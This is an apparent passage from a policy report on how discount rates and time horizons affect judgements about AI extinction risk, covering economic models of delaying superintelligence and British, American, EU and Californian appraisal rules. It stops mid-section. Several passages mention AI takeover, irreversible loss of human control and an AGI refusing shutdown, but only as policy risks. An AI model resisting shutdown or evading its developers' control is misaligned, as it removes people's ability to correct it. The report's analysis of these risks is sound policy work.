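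In both versions the benefit is that more people are alive at once. If the world could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total years lived would stay the same. A planner who cares only about that total would then accept no risk to extend lives. Anyone who thinks dying is worse than never being born would disagree, and would have to count the deaths of existing people separately from the births that replace them. Jones also points out that these models treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as no better than a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than these figures allow.

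### How much can extra wealth add?

Jones's AI either kills everyone at the start or is safe forever. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds disasters that come later. Its scenarios branch on whether transformative AI arrives (AI that does every economically valuable job better than people), whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals conflict with human welfare, and, if they don't at first, whether people will be unable to correct it when they later do. With probabilities p₁ to p₄ for these four events, the chance of doom is

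p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone who puts all four at one half gets 19 percent. The first route to doom is immediate, and the second may take decades.

The paper then compares a risky takeover with a future in which people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. This table shows the highest immediate risk of extinction that a planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30 percent a year:

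| η | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

According to the paper's text, a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk. Its results support this when η is 1, but mostly show the opposite when η is 1.5 or 2.

When η is 1, welfare has no ceiling, and the welfare gap between fast and slow growth widens every year. Giving more weight to later years therefore favours the gamble. When η is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and the gap widens at first but then closes as ordinary growth also brings people close to that ceiling. A very impatient planner gives little weight to the years when the gap is widest, and a very patient one cares mainly about the centuries after it has closed, so both accept less risk than a planner in between. When η is 1.5,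 the accepted risk peaks at a ρ of about 3.6 percent.

The tiny percentages come largely from how the paper measures welfare. It sets welfare to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. Their welfare is already so near its maximum that more wealth can add almost nothing. At an η of 2, a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. With Jones's value of life and the same η, a planner would accept a 4.9 percent risk for growth of 10 percent a year. The direction of the results for η above 1 is therefore more believable than their size.

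If extinction comes after the boom instead of at the start, a lower rate favours caution much more strongly, because each cut in the rate adds more to the later, permanent loss than to the earlier gain. Suppose AI brings 30 percent growth and is then certain to kill everyone. With an η of 1.5, the planner would accept this only if extinction were at least 118 years away at a ρ of 5 percent, 196 years at 3 percent, 613 years at 1 percent and 3,567 years at 0.2 percent. The same pattern appears when extinction is only possible. If an AI that people can't correct would kill everyone after 50 years, the acceptable chance of building one falls from 3.3 percent at a ρ of 5 percent to 0.08 percent at a ρ of 0.2 percent.

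Besides refusing the gamble, a cautious planner could pay to make AI safer. Suppose η is 1, growth is 30 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and another 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. To remove both risks, the planner would give up 18 percent of consumption every year at a ρ of 5 percent, 25 percent at 3 percent and 52 percent at 1 percent. The planner also becomes more willing to take the gamble as ρ falls. Both effects arise because a lower rate makes a good AI future more valuable, and so makes it worth more to reach it safely. A low discount rate can therefore be a reason both to oppose a ban on AI and to spend heavily on safety.

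### The value of waiting

People can also learn while they wait, so if they can't undo a decision, they may do better to delay it until they know more, even when going ahead now looks good on average.

Take a technology that produces one unit of benefit a year. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case anyone already using it will lose two units a year forever, starting in year 5. By then, everyone will know whether it is harmful. Adopting now gains five years of benefit but risks the permanent loss, whereas waiting gives up five years of benefit and avoids the loss completely. The break-even discount rate r solves

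1 − e^(-5r) = 0.1 × 2 × e^(-5r),

which gives 3.65 percent. At any lower rate it is better to wait. At 1 percent, waiting would be better even if the chance of harm were only 2.6 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some sectors can't switch back to the old one. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

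Let π be the current belief that a disaster is coming, a the yearly chance that it strikes if it is, and k the chance that a sector can't go back. The old technology improves at the rate g₀ and the new one at g₁, and z is the old technology's output as a fraction of the new one's. If both suit every sector equally well, a sector should adopt the new technology when its yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of what the new technology produces, would be less than

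1 + (ρ − g₁) × [(1 − z)/(πak) − z/(ρ − g₀)].

The first term inside the square brackets is the extra output from adopting today, divided by the chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck. The second is the value of the old technology that a stuck sector loses. The factor in front appears because the damage grows forever at the rate g₁, so each unit of it has a present value of 1/(ρ − g₁). As ρ falls towards g₁, this present value becomes enormous and fewer sectors should adopt. (An extra unit of output is always worth the same in this model, which amounts to an η of zero, so the discount rates on welfare and consumption are equal.)

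Acemoglu and Lensman use a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, and a one-in-two chance of being stuck. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, they find that full adoption should take about 40 years at a ρ of 4 percent. Changing only ρ in their formula gives:

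| Discount rate | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Year 14 | Year 29 | Year 36 |
| 4% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3% | Year 25 | Year 52 | Year 61 |

A lower discount rate slows adoption because adopting a year early gains only one year of extra output, while the damage is permanent. Faster progress also slows adoption over long periods, because the damage grows faster too. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years at a discount rate (ρ) of 4 percent.

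Companies would adopt the new technology sooner than this, since they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology could correct their incentives. The right tax on each sector is the expected present value of the damage that its companies ignore, which is proportional to 1/(ρ − g₁). Lowering ρ from 4 to 3 percent in the example multiplies the tax by 3.5. If officials can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

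The case for waiting depends on people being able to learn about the technology's dangers without using it. In the model, evidence about a disaster arrives at the same speed however few sectors have adopted the technology, but Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn more from early use. If so, a lower discount rate would favour careful trials in sectors that can easily stop using the technology, because the lessons would be useful for centuries. It would still count against adoption in sectors where stopping is difficult.

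### Delay when the world is already dangerous

The models so far assume that nothing threatens humanity while it waits. But nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist, and stopping technological progress would leave people living with them indefinitely.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the annual hazard of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The chance of long-run survival is e^(-H), where H is the sum of the hazard over all future years. If technology stops advancing at a level where the hazard is above zero, H grows without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually. Returning to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again. Faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous level, so in this model it can't reduce the chance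 of survival, and it raises that chance if technology eventually makes the world safe.

Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year for the next 50 years at the current pace of progress, and zero afterwards. Humanity has a 61 percent chance of surviving. Doubling that pace shortens the dangerous period to 25 years and raises the chance to 78 percent. With constant yearly welfare, the faster route raises the value of the future by 7 percent at a ρ of 3 percent, 17 percent at 1 percent and 27 percent at 0.1 percent. A lower rate favours speed here because the lasting benefit, a safe world, comes only after the dangerous period.

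Technology might never make the world safe by itself, so the same paper adds a planner who can buy safety. Potential consumption is A, and it grows with technology. The planner consumes a share x of it and gives up the rest to reduce the hazard, which is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1. New technology therefore raises the hazard unless people consume a smaller share of what they could. The best choice satisfies

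A × u'(Ax) = h'(x) × V,

where h'(x) is the rise in the hazard from consuming a slightly larger share and V is the discounted value of the future.

Impatience lowers V, so an impatient planner gives up less consumption for safety. Cutting ρ from 3 to 1 percent roughly triples V when the hazard is small. If β and η are both 2, tripling V cuts the chosen hazard by about half. Greater wealth also lowers the chosen hazard, because losing a unit of consumption matters less to rich people. If α is 1 and V stays fixed, each doubling of potential consumption lowers the chosen hazard by about a fifth. In the full model, the hazard can rise while people are fairly poor and fall once they are rich. This is the argument for the temporary dangerous period that Thorstad doubted.

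The conclusion applies to faster progress across all technologies together. Speeding up only the dangerous ones can increase risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct an example in which it makes an avoidable catastrophe certain. Speed also doesn't reduce risk that comes from developing a new technology rather than from the time spent with it. If building a certain AI system has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, building it sooner leaves that chance unchanged. In their revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk up to that rate, but beyond it, more consumption comes with more risk.

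*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to a pause in AI development. Slowing down adds months of exposure to existing systems and leaves the risk of each new step unchanged, unless people use the time to learn how to make those systems safer. In the paper's main scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control. If the AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development path with a larger safety budget, the chance falls to 8 percent. Under this plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

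That result holds only if safety research is productive enough. Gan calculates that research must be at least 57 percent as productive as in the main scenario to meet both a strict limit on monthly risk and a one-year limit on delay. If it is, a lower discount rate favours this kind of delay, because customers lose services for only a few years while people keep control permanently. If safety research achieves nothing, the delay adds exposure to risk, and a lower discount rate favours ending the dangerous period sooner.

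### Counting only people alive today

Waiting is dangerous for people already alive, even if the world is otherwise safe, because they are ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching AI that far exceeds human abilities would be best for these people, leaving future generations out of the analysis. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

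Without superintelligence, the average person in the model has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is now or never and nobody discounts, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. A lower discount rate favours launching because most of the extra years are centuries away. The limit is 61 percent at a ρ of 1.5 percent and 44 percent at 3 percent.

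Waiting makes the launch safer but lets more people die first. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction from launching today, and s the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best time to launch is

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. A higher ρ makes t larger. The reward for a successful launch lies mostly in the distant future, so discounting shrinks it, while the years that people would lose in a failed launch are near and keep most of their weight.

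Bostrom also considers lives that are better as well as longer, and here the effect of discounting can reverse. These are the best delays when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year:

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Lives are longer but no better | Longer and twice as good | Longer and ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
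| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |

Lowering the discount rate ρ from 3 percent to zero brings the launch forward by two years if AI only lengthens lives, but delays it by five years if AI also makes them ten times as good. An impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life, which begins as soon as the launch succeeds. With no time preference, the quality of life hardly matters, because 1,400 years of life is so much more than 40 that people care mainly about surviving to enjoy it.

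How quickly research reduces the risk matters even more. If the risk halves every year, the best delay without discounting is about four years. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately at a 50 percent risk, since waiting would lose more lives than it saved. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after the first capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. In many of his more detailed scenarios, it is therefore best to pause at that point for between a few months and a few years, and in some it is best to reach that point faster.

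Medical progress without superintelligence would change these results. If death rates fell to the post-launch level before the launch, existing people could wait for safer AI and lose little. Bostrom finds that a ρ of 1.5 percent then leads to long delays when the initial risk is high. At 3 percent the delays lengthen much less, because impatience for a better life replaces the fear of dying as the reason to launch early.

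### Does the surgery comparison work?

Unlike a patient's death in surgery, extinction leaves no one alive to have children, and Bostrom deliberately excludes the people who would have been born later. To include them, we can apply his formula to a population that births keep constant, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year before and after the launch. If AI makes life twice as good, and the risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 14 years at a ρ of 3 percent, 19 years at 1.5 percent and 44 years at zero. A planner with no time preference would therefore wait until the risk was below half a percent, but would launch after nine years, at a risk of 19 percent, if only existing people counted.

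So once future generations count, a lower discount rate favours a much longer delay. The ordinary deaths that drive Bostrom's result don't affect this calculation, because other people are born and total welfare stays the same. Someone could reasonably reject that treatment of death and still think Bostrom's version ignores too much. If AI also cut the background hazard to a tenth of its present level, the best delay without discounting would be 38 years instead of 44, so on these numbers AI's effect on existing dangers makes only a modest difference.

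The size of the gain is also uncertain. If superintelligence gave people 20 extra years instead of 1,360, the acceptable risk in the now-or-never case would be 33 percent instead of 97, even with no discounting. Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and immediate death. When Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each extra year somewhat less than the one before, the best delays become longer, but not dramatically.

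A launch also differs from an operation because nobody could opt out of it. People would disagree about when to launch, because those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would justify launching earlier. Their need is a strong reason to speed up medicine, but it less clearly entitles a government or a company to impose a large risk of death on everyone else, including children who could expect to live another 70 years.

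Bostrom doesn't treat the best launch date as a policy recommendation. A badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and a temporary pause might become permanent. The launch could also be postponed repeatedly if each new group in charge is healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. These are good reasons to care about how a government carries out a pause, but they don't change whether a lower discount rate favours caution or speed.

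### What lasts in each model

The last column gives the effect of lowering ρ, with "caution" meaning a later launch or a smaller accepted risk.

| Model | Who counts | What is permanent | A lower rate favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, simple model | A constant population, forever | Both the extra consumption and extinction | Neither |
| Jones, AI raises growth only (η above 1) | Everyone who will ever live | Extinction; ordinary growth closes the gap in welfare | Caution |
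| Jones, AI also lengthens lives | Everyone, including the extra people alive | Extinction and a larger population | Speed |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, immediate risk, η of 1 | All generations | Extinction, and a welfare gain that keeps growing | Speed, with more safety spending |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, immediate risk, η of 1.5 | All generations | Extinction; the gain from faster growth fades | Caution, once ρ is below about 3.6% |
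| *The Economics of p(doom)*, certain extinction after a boom | All generations | Extinction, which comes after the gain | Caution |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | One representative household, forever | Damage in sectors that can't go back | Caution |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | All generations | Extinction, or the safety that technology eventually brings | Faster progress overall, with more safety spending |
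| Bostrom, longer lives only | People alive today | Each person's death | Speed |
| Bostrom, lives also much better | People alive today | Each person's death; the better life starts at launch | Caution |
| Bostrom's formula with all generations included | A constant population, until extinction | Extinction; waiting only postpones the better life | Caution |

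## What discount rates and time limits do governments use?

Officials who assess a policy seldom choose ρ or η themselves. They take a discount rate, usually a rate on consumption, from central guidance and apply it for as many years as the guidance allows. The American rates for regulations have changed twice since 2023, and Britain lowered its main rate in October 2026.

### American regulations return to 3 and 7 percent

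American agencies assess regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version has two discount rates, 3 percent for consumption and 7 percent for investment, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a network that monitors federal environmental data. Agencies use both rates, so the benefits of a rule that pays off in the distant future can exceed its costs at 3 percent but not at 7 percent.

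In November 2023, OMB (2023) replaced the old version with one that set a single starting rate of 2 percent. The National Law Review reported that OMB dropped the 7 percent rate to reflect newer economic research.

OMB (2023) based its 2 percent discount rate on the real yields of ten-year government bonds. These averaged 1.7 percent over the 30 years to 2022, and OMB added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation. Because the rate relies on a 30-year average, fear of an AI catastrophe would have changed it slowly. If real yields rose by one percentage point and stayed there for three years, the average would rise by only a tenth of a point.

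The rate fell gradually for effects after 2079, reaching 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172, according to the American Economic Association. OMB planned to update all these figures every three years.

The new Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. In February 2025, following an executive order from President Trump, OMB withdrew it and reinstated the 2003 version, so the 2 percent rate had applied to most final rules for only a few weeks.

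Federal spending programmes have their own guidance, Circular A-94. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) updated the circular's rates on 6 March 2026, in line with the interest rates and inflation assumed in the federal budget. A rule requiring companies to test their AI models would normally fall under A-4, while a programme to fund safety research would fall under A-94.

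### Britain moves from 3.5 to 3 percent

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) when they propose significant public spending, and should also use it to assess regulations. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, last updated it on 28 October 2026 to change the approach to discounting.

The old headline rate was 3.5 percent. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), published that February, builds it from the Ramsey rule, with a 1 percent allowance for catastrophe in the place of h. (HM Treasury writes δ for pure time preference, L for the allowance and μ for η. It uses ρ for the sum of the first two.) An independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3 percent and changed most of the parts:

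| Part of the discount rate on consumption | February 2026 guidance | June 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth term (ηg) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rounding, after comparison with other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Catastrophe allowance | 1% | 1%, with a new meaning |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

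The 2 percent growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, and Freeman and Groom thought it was out of date. They also compared their result with real yields on British government bonds, which in June 2026 were 1.7 percent at ten years and 2.2 percent at 30 years. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to review the official rate early if it and bond yields move far apart. A rise in yields caused by fear of AI could therefore prompt a review, but it wouldn't change the rate automatically.

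The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3 percent rate in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The university names only two of the accepted changes, the lower headline rate and a review every five years, so this report treats the review's other figures as proposals. Some departments will take time to adopt the changes. The Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), which lists the values transport planners use, had discount rate changes scheduled for December 2026.

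Lowering the discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent raises the present value of a benefit 30 years away by 16 percent. That helps anyone proposing an AI safety policy, but the uncertainty about whether such a policy works is much larger.

### What the catastrophe allowance covers

A risk of 1 percent a year compounds to 63 percent over a century. If the Treasury's allowance measured the chance of human extinction, it would imply that humanity will last about 100 years on average, and that the yearly risk is ten times Stern's figure.

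The Treasury's allowance covers more than the risk of human extinction. The Treasury describes it as covering unpredictable risks that officials don't normally include in an appraisal, such as disruption from a natural disaster unconnected with the project. It also includes a small premium because most projects bring the largest benefits when people are already well off. The Treasury tells officials who work on foreign aid that the probability of catastrophe can differ significantly between countries, which could hardly be true of the probability of human extinction.

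Freeman and Groom say the allowance is assumed to combine existential risk, individual deaths and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. It therefore doesn't provide an official estimate of h. An analyst who used the 1 percent as the chance of extinction when assessing an AI safety policy would start from a number that doesn't measure that risk, and could count the same danger twice.

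HM Treasury also says that a high allowance implies consuming relatively more in the near term, because bad shocks may be coming. This is much like the paradox of doom. As before, it is a reason to spend less on a railway that a disaster might destroy, but not to spend less on preventing the disaster.

Freeman and Groom would keep the 1 percent but treat it entirely as a risk premium. They would do so because most public projects help people more in good times than in bad, and extra benefits add less to people's welfare when they are rich. The discount rate would no longer include the risk of individual deaths, and analysts would account for obsolescence when they forecast a project's benefits. Disasters that people survive would lower the rate instead of raising it, through the new adjustment of −0.5 percent.

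The change of sign is right, because extinction would leave nobody to receive a future benefit, while a survivable disaster would leave people who need it more. If consumption halves and η is 1.25, an extra unit of goods does people 2.4 times as much good. Suppose that anyone alive in year 30 will receive the same benefit whether or not consumption has fallen. A 10 percent chance of extinction before then cuts the benefit's expected value by 10 percent, while a 10 percent chance that consumption halves raises it by about 14 percent.

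The review proposes a lower rate for what it calls social insurance, meaning projects that protect society from severe shocks and pay off most when the economy is doing very badly. Its examples include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects, a 0.5 percentage point reduction would replace the 1 percent charge, bringing the overall rate down to 1.5 percent. Departments would need the Treasury's permission to use this rate. Some other governments already publish schedules that link a project's discount rate to how closely its benefits follow the economy, but Freeman and Groom understand that officials there have been slow to use them.

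An AI safety programme that kept electricity and food supplies running after an AI-assisted attack would probably count as social insurance, since people would be poorer just when they needed it. The case is weaker for a programme that guards against a loss of control during an AI boom. People might then be far richer than they are today, so a programme that saved them a fixed quantity of goods would provide its benefit when they were well off. If they stood to lose their lives or their say in the future, the better argument for a low discount rate would be that wealth doesn't make those losses smaller.

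### Rates for later years and for lives

Both the Treasury and its reviewers lower the rate for later years because they are unsure what the economy will be like by then. Each rate in this table applies only to the years in its row, so an analyst using the February guidance would discount a loss in year 50 at 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and 3 percent for the remaining 20.

| Years from now | February 2026: standard | February 2026: health | Review: standard | Review: social insurance |
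|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3% | 1.29% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.07% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

The review's discount rates fall less steeply. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary swings in British consumption since 1830 were too small and too short-lived to justify much of a decline in the rate. The main reason for a declining rate is the chance that growth will settle at a persistently lower level.

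The Treasury applies the 1.5 percent health rate to effects on people's health or lives. It leaves out the growth term because an extra year of life benefits people no less when they are richer, so the health rate is roughly a discount rate on welfare.

Under the February guidance, officials would discount deaths caused by AI at the health rate, but everything that doesn't concern health or life at the standard rate. If AI systems left people healthy and comfortable but powerless, an official who managed to price their loss of control would have to discount it like a loss of goods. If the price stayed fixed, the loss would keep 36 percent of its weight after 30 years, compared with 64 percent at the health rate.

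Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate discount rate for health. Departments would put a money value on health in each future year, perhaps raising that value by about 2 percent annually, and then discount it at the same rate as other costs and benefits. With that 2 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, a death 30 years away would count for 75 percent as much as a death today. If analysts forgot to raise the value, the same death would count for only 41 percent as much.

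### Limits that work like an infinite discount rate

A time limit on an appraisal gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards. HM Treasury has limited present value calculations to 125 years since 2018, so an entrenchment that began in year 150 would not count. The limit would also exclude part of a permanent harm that starts in year 30, and the size of that part depends on what people lose. If they lose the same quantity of goods every year, 9 percent of the harm's present value comes after year 125 at the February standard rates. The share is 36 percent if they lose the same amount of welfare every year and the analyst uses the health rates. Both figures assume that the last rate in the schedule continues indefinitely.

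Shorter time limits matter more. Suppose an inspectorate for AI systems costs $100 million a year for ten years and prevents an expected loss of $5 billion in year 30. Its benefits are 2.4 times its costs at a 3 percent discount rate and equal to them at 6.7 percent. But a ten-year budget would include all of the cost and none of the benefit, even at a discount rate of zero. That is fine for a budget's purpose, which is to track what a government will spend and collect, but the total doesn't show whether the inspectorate is worth funding.

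National risk registers, which list the emergencies governments should prepare for, can have the same effect if they cover only the next few years. Ord estimates existential risk at one in six over a century. If that risk is spread evenly, a register with a five-year horizon would show a chance of only 0.9 percent. The register would leave out a danger that couldn't begin for 30 years, even if people needed to start work on it now.

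### Future generations and losses without a price

The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) set extra rules for effects more than 50 years away that involve very large and practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. The February 2026 version cites Stern's view that pure time preference is not ethically defensible in such cases. For any proposal that runs beyond 50 years, officials must therefore do a second assessment with ρ set to zero and explain the difference in the results.

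This second test removes only half a percentage point from the initial rate. A loss in year 100 keeps 7.7 percent of its weight instead of 5.1 percent. The growth term and the catastrophe allowance, which accounted for most of the original discounting, remain.

Freeman and Groom would drop the second test because they want the Treasury to have one view of social welfare and one rate for each combination of date and risk. Departments would instead show ministers the undiscounted benefits for each year, so they could discuss fairness separately. For effects beyond 125 years, analysts would have to work out the consequences for people's welfare directly instead of using a set rate. The review recommends the same for projects large enough to change the economy's growth rate, which would presumably include major decisions about advanced AI.

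I think that is better than extending a standard discount rate to year 150, where a small error in the rate has a very large effect. But the calculation is much harder for officials. If they don't have the time or data to do it, they may give the harm no value at all, which is worse than using an imperfect number.

Freeman and Groom recommend real options methods for irreversible losses. These methods quantify the value of waiting described earlier. Their recommendation appears in a passage about the environment that mentions "extinction or lock-in", but it applies equally to AI.

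Some losses have no price because nothing can replace what people lose. The review suggests treating these roughly as Britain treats carbon emissions, where the government sets a target and officials price emissions according to the cost of meeting it. For AI, ministers would have to decide the highest chance of losing control they would accept, and officials would base the price on the cost of staying below it. Nobody would need to estimate what humanity's control over its future is worth in dollars. Ministers would still have to make a hard moral judgement, but they would make it openly when they chose the target.

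### A harm in 2056 and a harm in 2176

Suppose AI-assisted sabotage will destroy $1 billion worth of property, in today's prices, either 30 or 150 years from now. These are the present values under each set of rules, with annual compounding:

| Rules | Harm in year 30 | Harm in year 150 |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 circular at 7% | $131 million | $39,000 |
| US, 2003 circular at 3% | $412 million | $12 million |
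| US, 2023 circular (withdrawn) | $552 million | no set rate, because the schedule ended in 2172 |
| Britain, February 2026 standard rates | $356 million | not counted, because of the 125-year limit |
| Britain, February 2026 test with ρ at zero | $412 million | $30 million |
| Britain, review's standard rates | $412 million | $26 million, if the last rate continued |
| Britain, review's social insurance rates | $640 million | $233 million, if the last rate continued |

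If the sabotage killed people instead, and the government valued their lives at $1 billion in total, the harm in year 30 would count as $640 million today at the February health rate. The harm in year 150 would count as nothing, because the 125-year limit also applies to deaths.

The highest figure for the harm in year 30 is about five times the lowest. A programme that cost $1 million now and reduced the chance of that harm by one percentage point would pay for itself in every row of the table. If the harm came in year 150, the same programme would pay for itself only at the social insurance rates.

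## Are loss of control and entrenchment discounted out of AI policy?

A discount rate can shrink a harm only if officials have included that harm in a calculation. The European Union, Britain and California have all published their reasoning for major AI laws or proposals, and the discount rate had little or no effect on that reasoning. Long-run harms were missing for other reasons, so a lower rate would not have added them.

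### What three governments counted

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal that became the EU's AI Act, lists six main problems. Two are threats to people's safety and violations of their fundamental rights. The other four are weak enforcement powers, legal uncertainty, public mistrust, and national rules that would divide the single market. The list doesn't include a lasting loss of control. The assessment mentions that AI systems can act with little human intervention, but its example of a harmful side effect is an industrial robot that hurts someone in a situation its designers didn't foresee.

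Commission officials estimated what their options would cost but did not put a monetary value on the benefits. Under mandatory rules for high-risk systems, they expected companies to spend at most €500 million on compliance and about €100 million on verification by 2025. They estimated that human oversight, the requirement most relevant to keeping control, would cost a company using such a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. But they rated how well each option would work with zero to three plus signs, which cannot be discounted.

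It's unclear why loss of control is missing. In 2021, officials may have thought it too unlikely, too remote, or outside the purpose of a law about the single market. The EU later dealt with the gap by listing loss of control in its code of practice for general-purpose AI as one of four systemic risks that need assessment (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

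Britain went further in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) names existential risk and describes how artificial general intelligence might refuse to let people turn it off. It calls building the capacity to regulate such systems prudent. Officials then compared three options over ten years at a discount rate of 3.5 percent:

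| Option | Cost | Priced benefit | Reduction in AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for existing regulators, without new legal duties | £203 million | £36 million | Low |
| A legal duty on existing regulators, with central support (preferred) | £387 million | £36 million | Medium |
| A new AI regulator with mandatory rules | £7,567 million | £57 million | High |

The only benefit given a monetary value is extra profit for AI companies. Officials assumed that regulation would make people trust AI slightly more, and so buy more of it and share more data. For the preferred option, they put the gain in trust at 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which would raise profits from consumer spending by £2.7 million in 2023. The last column has no monetary value, so it doesn't affect the totals.

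A lower discount rate would have made all three options look worse, because their costs far exceed their priced benefits. At a rate of zero, the net cost of the preferred option rises from £351 million to about £410 million. Officials recommended that option despite its net cost, so they must have given some weight to benefits they hadn't priced. It is impossible to tell whether a lower existential risk was one of them.

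The department explained that AI risks are numerous, depend on context and often have no financial value. It estimated that if AI caused 1 percent of workplace discrimination in Britain, and regulation prevented a tenth of that, the gain would be roughly £100 million. That is nearly three times the preferred option's entire priced benefit, but officials left it out of the totals.

They could have made an equally rough calculation for extinction. Suppose it would kill 67 million people in Britain in ten years' time, and a life is worth £2 million. The loss is then £95 trillion after discounting at 3.5 percent, and the preferred option breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 270,000. The discount rate hardly changes this threshold, which is 1 in 320,000 without any discounting. Nobody knows whether the option would have lowered the risk by that much, but ministers would have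 seen how large a reduction they needed to believe in to justify it.

California's SB 53 covers loss of control of AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition includes incidents caused by a model evading the control of its developer or user.

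This definition has no discount rate or time limit. Its $1 billion threshold determines which risks count, but not how much a company should spend on them. A disaster that kills 51 people therefore belongs to the same category as one that kills everybody.

The definition excludes entrenchment because it requires a "single incident". If companies and officials handed decisions to AI systems over 20 years until nobody could take them back, there might be no incident to point to. The committee's analysis warns that people who control powerful systems could use them to suppress dissent, and it calls the possible consequences for democracy profound. But the definition covers these consequences only if they also involve deaths, injuries or property damage on the required scale. One reason for requiring an incident may be that a company can recognise and report one more easily than a slow change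 in who holds power.

In California, developers could also exclude loss of control on the grounds that it is improbable. They set their own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and a developer that thought loss of control very unlikely might not treat it as "material".

| Decision | Long-run harm named | Price | Time horizon | Discount rate | Main reason it drops out |
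|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2021 | Not among the six main problems | None | Costs estimated to 2025 | No role in scoring the options | Officials didn't list it |
| Britain, 2023 | Existential risk | None | Ten years | 3.5% | It had no monetary value |
| California, 2025 | Loss of control, but not gradual entrenchment | None | None in the definition | None | Entrenchment may involve no single incident |

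### How much does each omission remove?

Imagine that a British official values a policy that would prevent human extinction in year 12. These are the shares of the benefit that would remain if the official made just one of the following choices:

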